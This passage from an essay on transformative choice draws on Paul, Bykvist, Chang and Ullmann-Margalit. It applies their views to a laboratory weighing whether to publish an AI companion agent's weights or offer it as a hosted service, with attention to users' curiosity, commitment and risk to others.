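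Bykvist also argues that the proposal brings back the problem it was meant to solve. If the value of a revelation depends on how it feels to have it, a person who has never been a parent doesn't know the value of discovering what parenthood is like. Paul might reply that all revelations feel much the same, but discovering the taste of Vegemite is very unlike discovering parenthood. Or she might reply that revelations are alike in the respects that matter, so people can judge a new one by those they have already had. But then people could also judge parenthood from what they already know of lost sleep and of loving someone vulnerable, and wouldn't need to consider revelation at all.

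Bykvist's own, simpler suggestion is that people often just want to know what something is like, and they can weigh this curiosity against morality, safety and everything else they care about. For example, suppose a user accepts the most pessimistic estimate of the agent, −1.56, but finding out what life with it is like is worth 2 to her. The total is 0.44, so she has reason to try it, while a neighbour who accepts the same estimate but has no such curiosity does not.

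The value of discovery can therefore justify a user's choice to take part in a trial without justifying the laboratory's choice to publish. Managers who released the agent out of curiosity would be putting other people at risk to satisfy it. What society would learn from the release could be a good reason for it, but that is the ordinary value of information. That value depends on whether people can still act on what they learn, and it has to outweigh the harm to those who bear the risk.

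### Committing when reasons run out

Chang thinks Paul's proposal misunderstands what people are choosing. A person deciding whether to have a child is mainly deciding whether to bring someone into the world, not whether to acquire knowledge. In Chang's alternative, the choice itself can change the person making it.

The argument starts from options that are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose having a child and remaining child-free are each better in some ways, but neither is better overall. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a part-time nanny, would make it the better option, but often it doesn't.

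In such a case, a person has run out of what Chang calls given reasons, which are those that don't depend on their will. They can then commit to one option, for instance by committing themselves to forming a bond with a child. Chang holds that this commitment creates a new reason, which can give them most reason to have the child. It also makes them a different sort of person, one for whom the two lives are no longer on a par. Someone who picks arbitrarily, or has a child because all their friends are doing so, creates no such reason.

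One worry is that people could justify anything by committing to it. Chang answers that given reasons come first. If having a child would make someone suicidal, no commitment could make it the right choice. The broader view that an act of will can be a source of reasons remains controversial, according to the Stanford entry.

A laboratory could easily mistake its own ignorance for parity. Publishing is worth between −1.56 and 1.6, depending on p, and holding back is worth 0, so neither looks better. Making publishing slightly better, by 0.1, wouldn't settle the choice either, because its value would still range from −1.46 to 1.7. But if p is 0.08, the given reasons favor holding back, and the managers don't know it. They can tell ignorance from parity by asking whether they would still be torn if they learned the true value of p. If not, they need more evidence or a safer option, and a commitment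 to openness can't replace either.

Even when options really are on a par, a commitment creates reasons only for the person who makes it. If the managers were equally drawn to building a tutor for children and a reading aid for blind people, they could reasonably commit themselves to one, but they couldn't commit their users to valuing the agent.

Commitment has a better use in choices made for others. Chang describes a parent who commits to her child's needs and interests, and so has an extra reason to give the child a toy the child wants. If the toy would be bad for the child, the parent still shouldn't buy it. A laboratory could commit to its users in the same way, by promising to keep their records available and to help them leave. These promises would give the laboratory stronger reasons to look after its users once it has released the agent, but they don't show that it should release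 the agent.

### When reasons don't decide

Ullmann-Margalit doubted that reasons could settle the most fundamental choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in 1977 she and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser had extended the idea of picking without a reason, as people do among identical tins, to major choices. If people can choose their basic values, they can't use those same values to justify the choice without arguing in a circle. Choosing without sufficient reasons can even seem more authentic, because nothing outside the person determines who they become.

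Chang suggests that, in a theory of rational choice, the decision between a person's earlier and later preferences could depend on what an ideal version of that person, who knew every relevant fact about their present and future, would prefer. This would settle the matter in principle, but a laboratory that doesn't know what ten years with the agent are like doesn't know what the ideal user would prefer either.

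Someone who takes a leap of faith into a new life may reasonably feel that they owe nobody an explanation, since they are the one who has to live it, but people who decide for others can't. The encyclopedia points out that if transformative choices can't be rational, then neither can a judge's decision to send someone to prison for decades, since prison is likely to transform them. A prisoner sentenced to thirty years would have good grounds to object if the judge explained the sentence as a leap of faith.

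Ullmann-Margalit's advice to take smaller, more reversible steps can also guide choices made for others. The encyclopedia suggests that for prisons this would mean making life inside more like life outside and giving prisoners a meaningful chance of early parole. It also cites the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's argument that a life sentence without parole prevents anyone from taking later evidence into account, even though people are known to change. Publishing a model's weights has the same defect, whereas a hosted service with a fixed review date at least lets the laboratory respond to what it learns about its users.

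The managers also have to justify the attitude to risk built into their rule. Someone may gamble with her own life because she enjoys risk, but she has no reason to think that thousands of strangers share her attitude. This is a reason to give bad outcomes extra weight when the people who might suffer them haven't chosen the risk. Too much caution would also impose the managers' attitude on others, including a lonely person who understands the danger and wants the agent anyway. Offering hosted access to adults who ask for it lets more people act on their own attitudes than publishing or refusing would. However, it does nothing for the friends and relatives who never chose to be affected.
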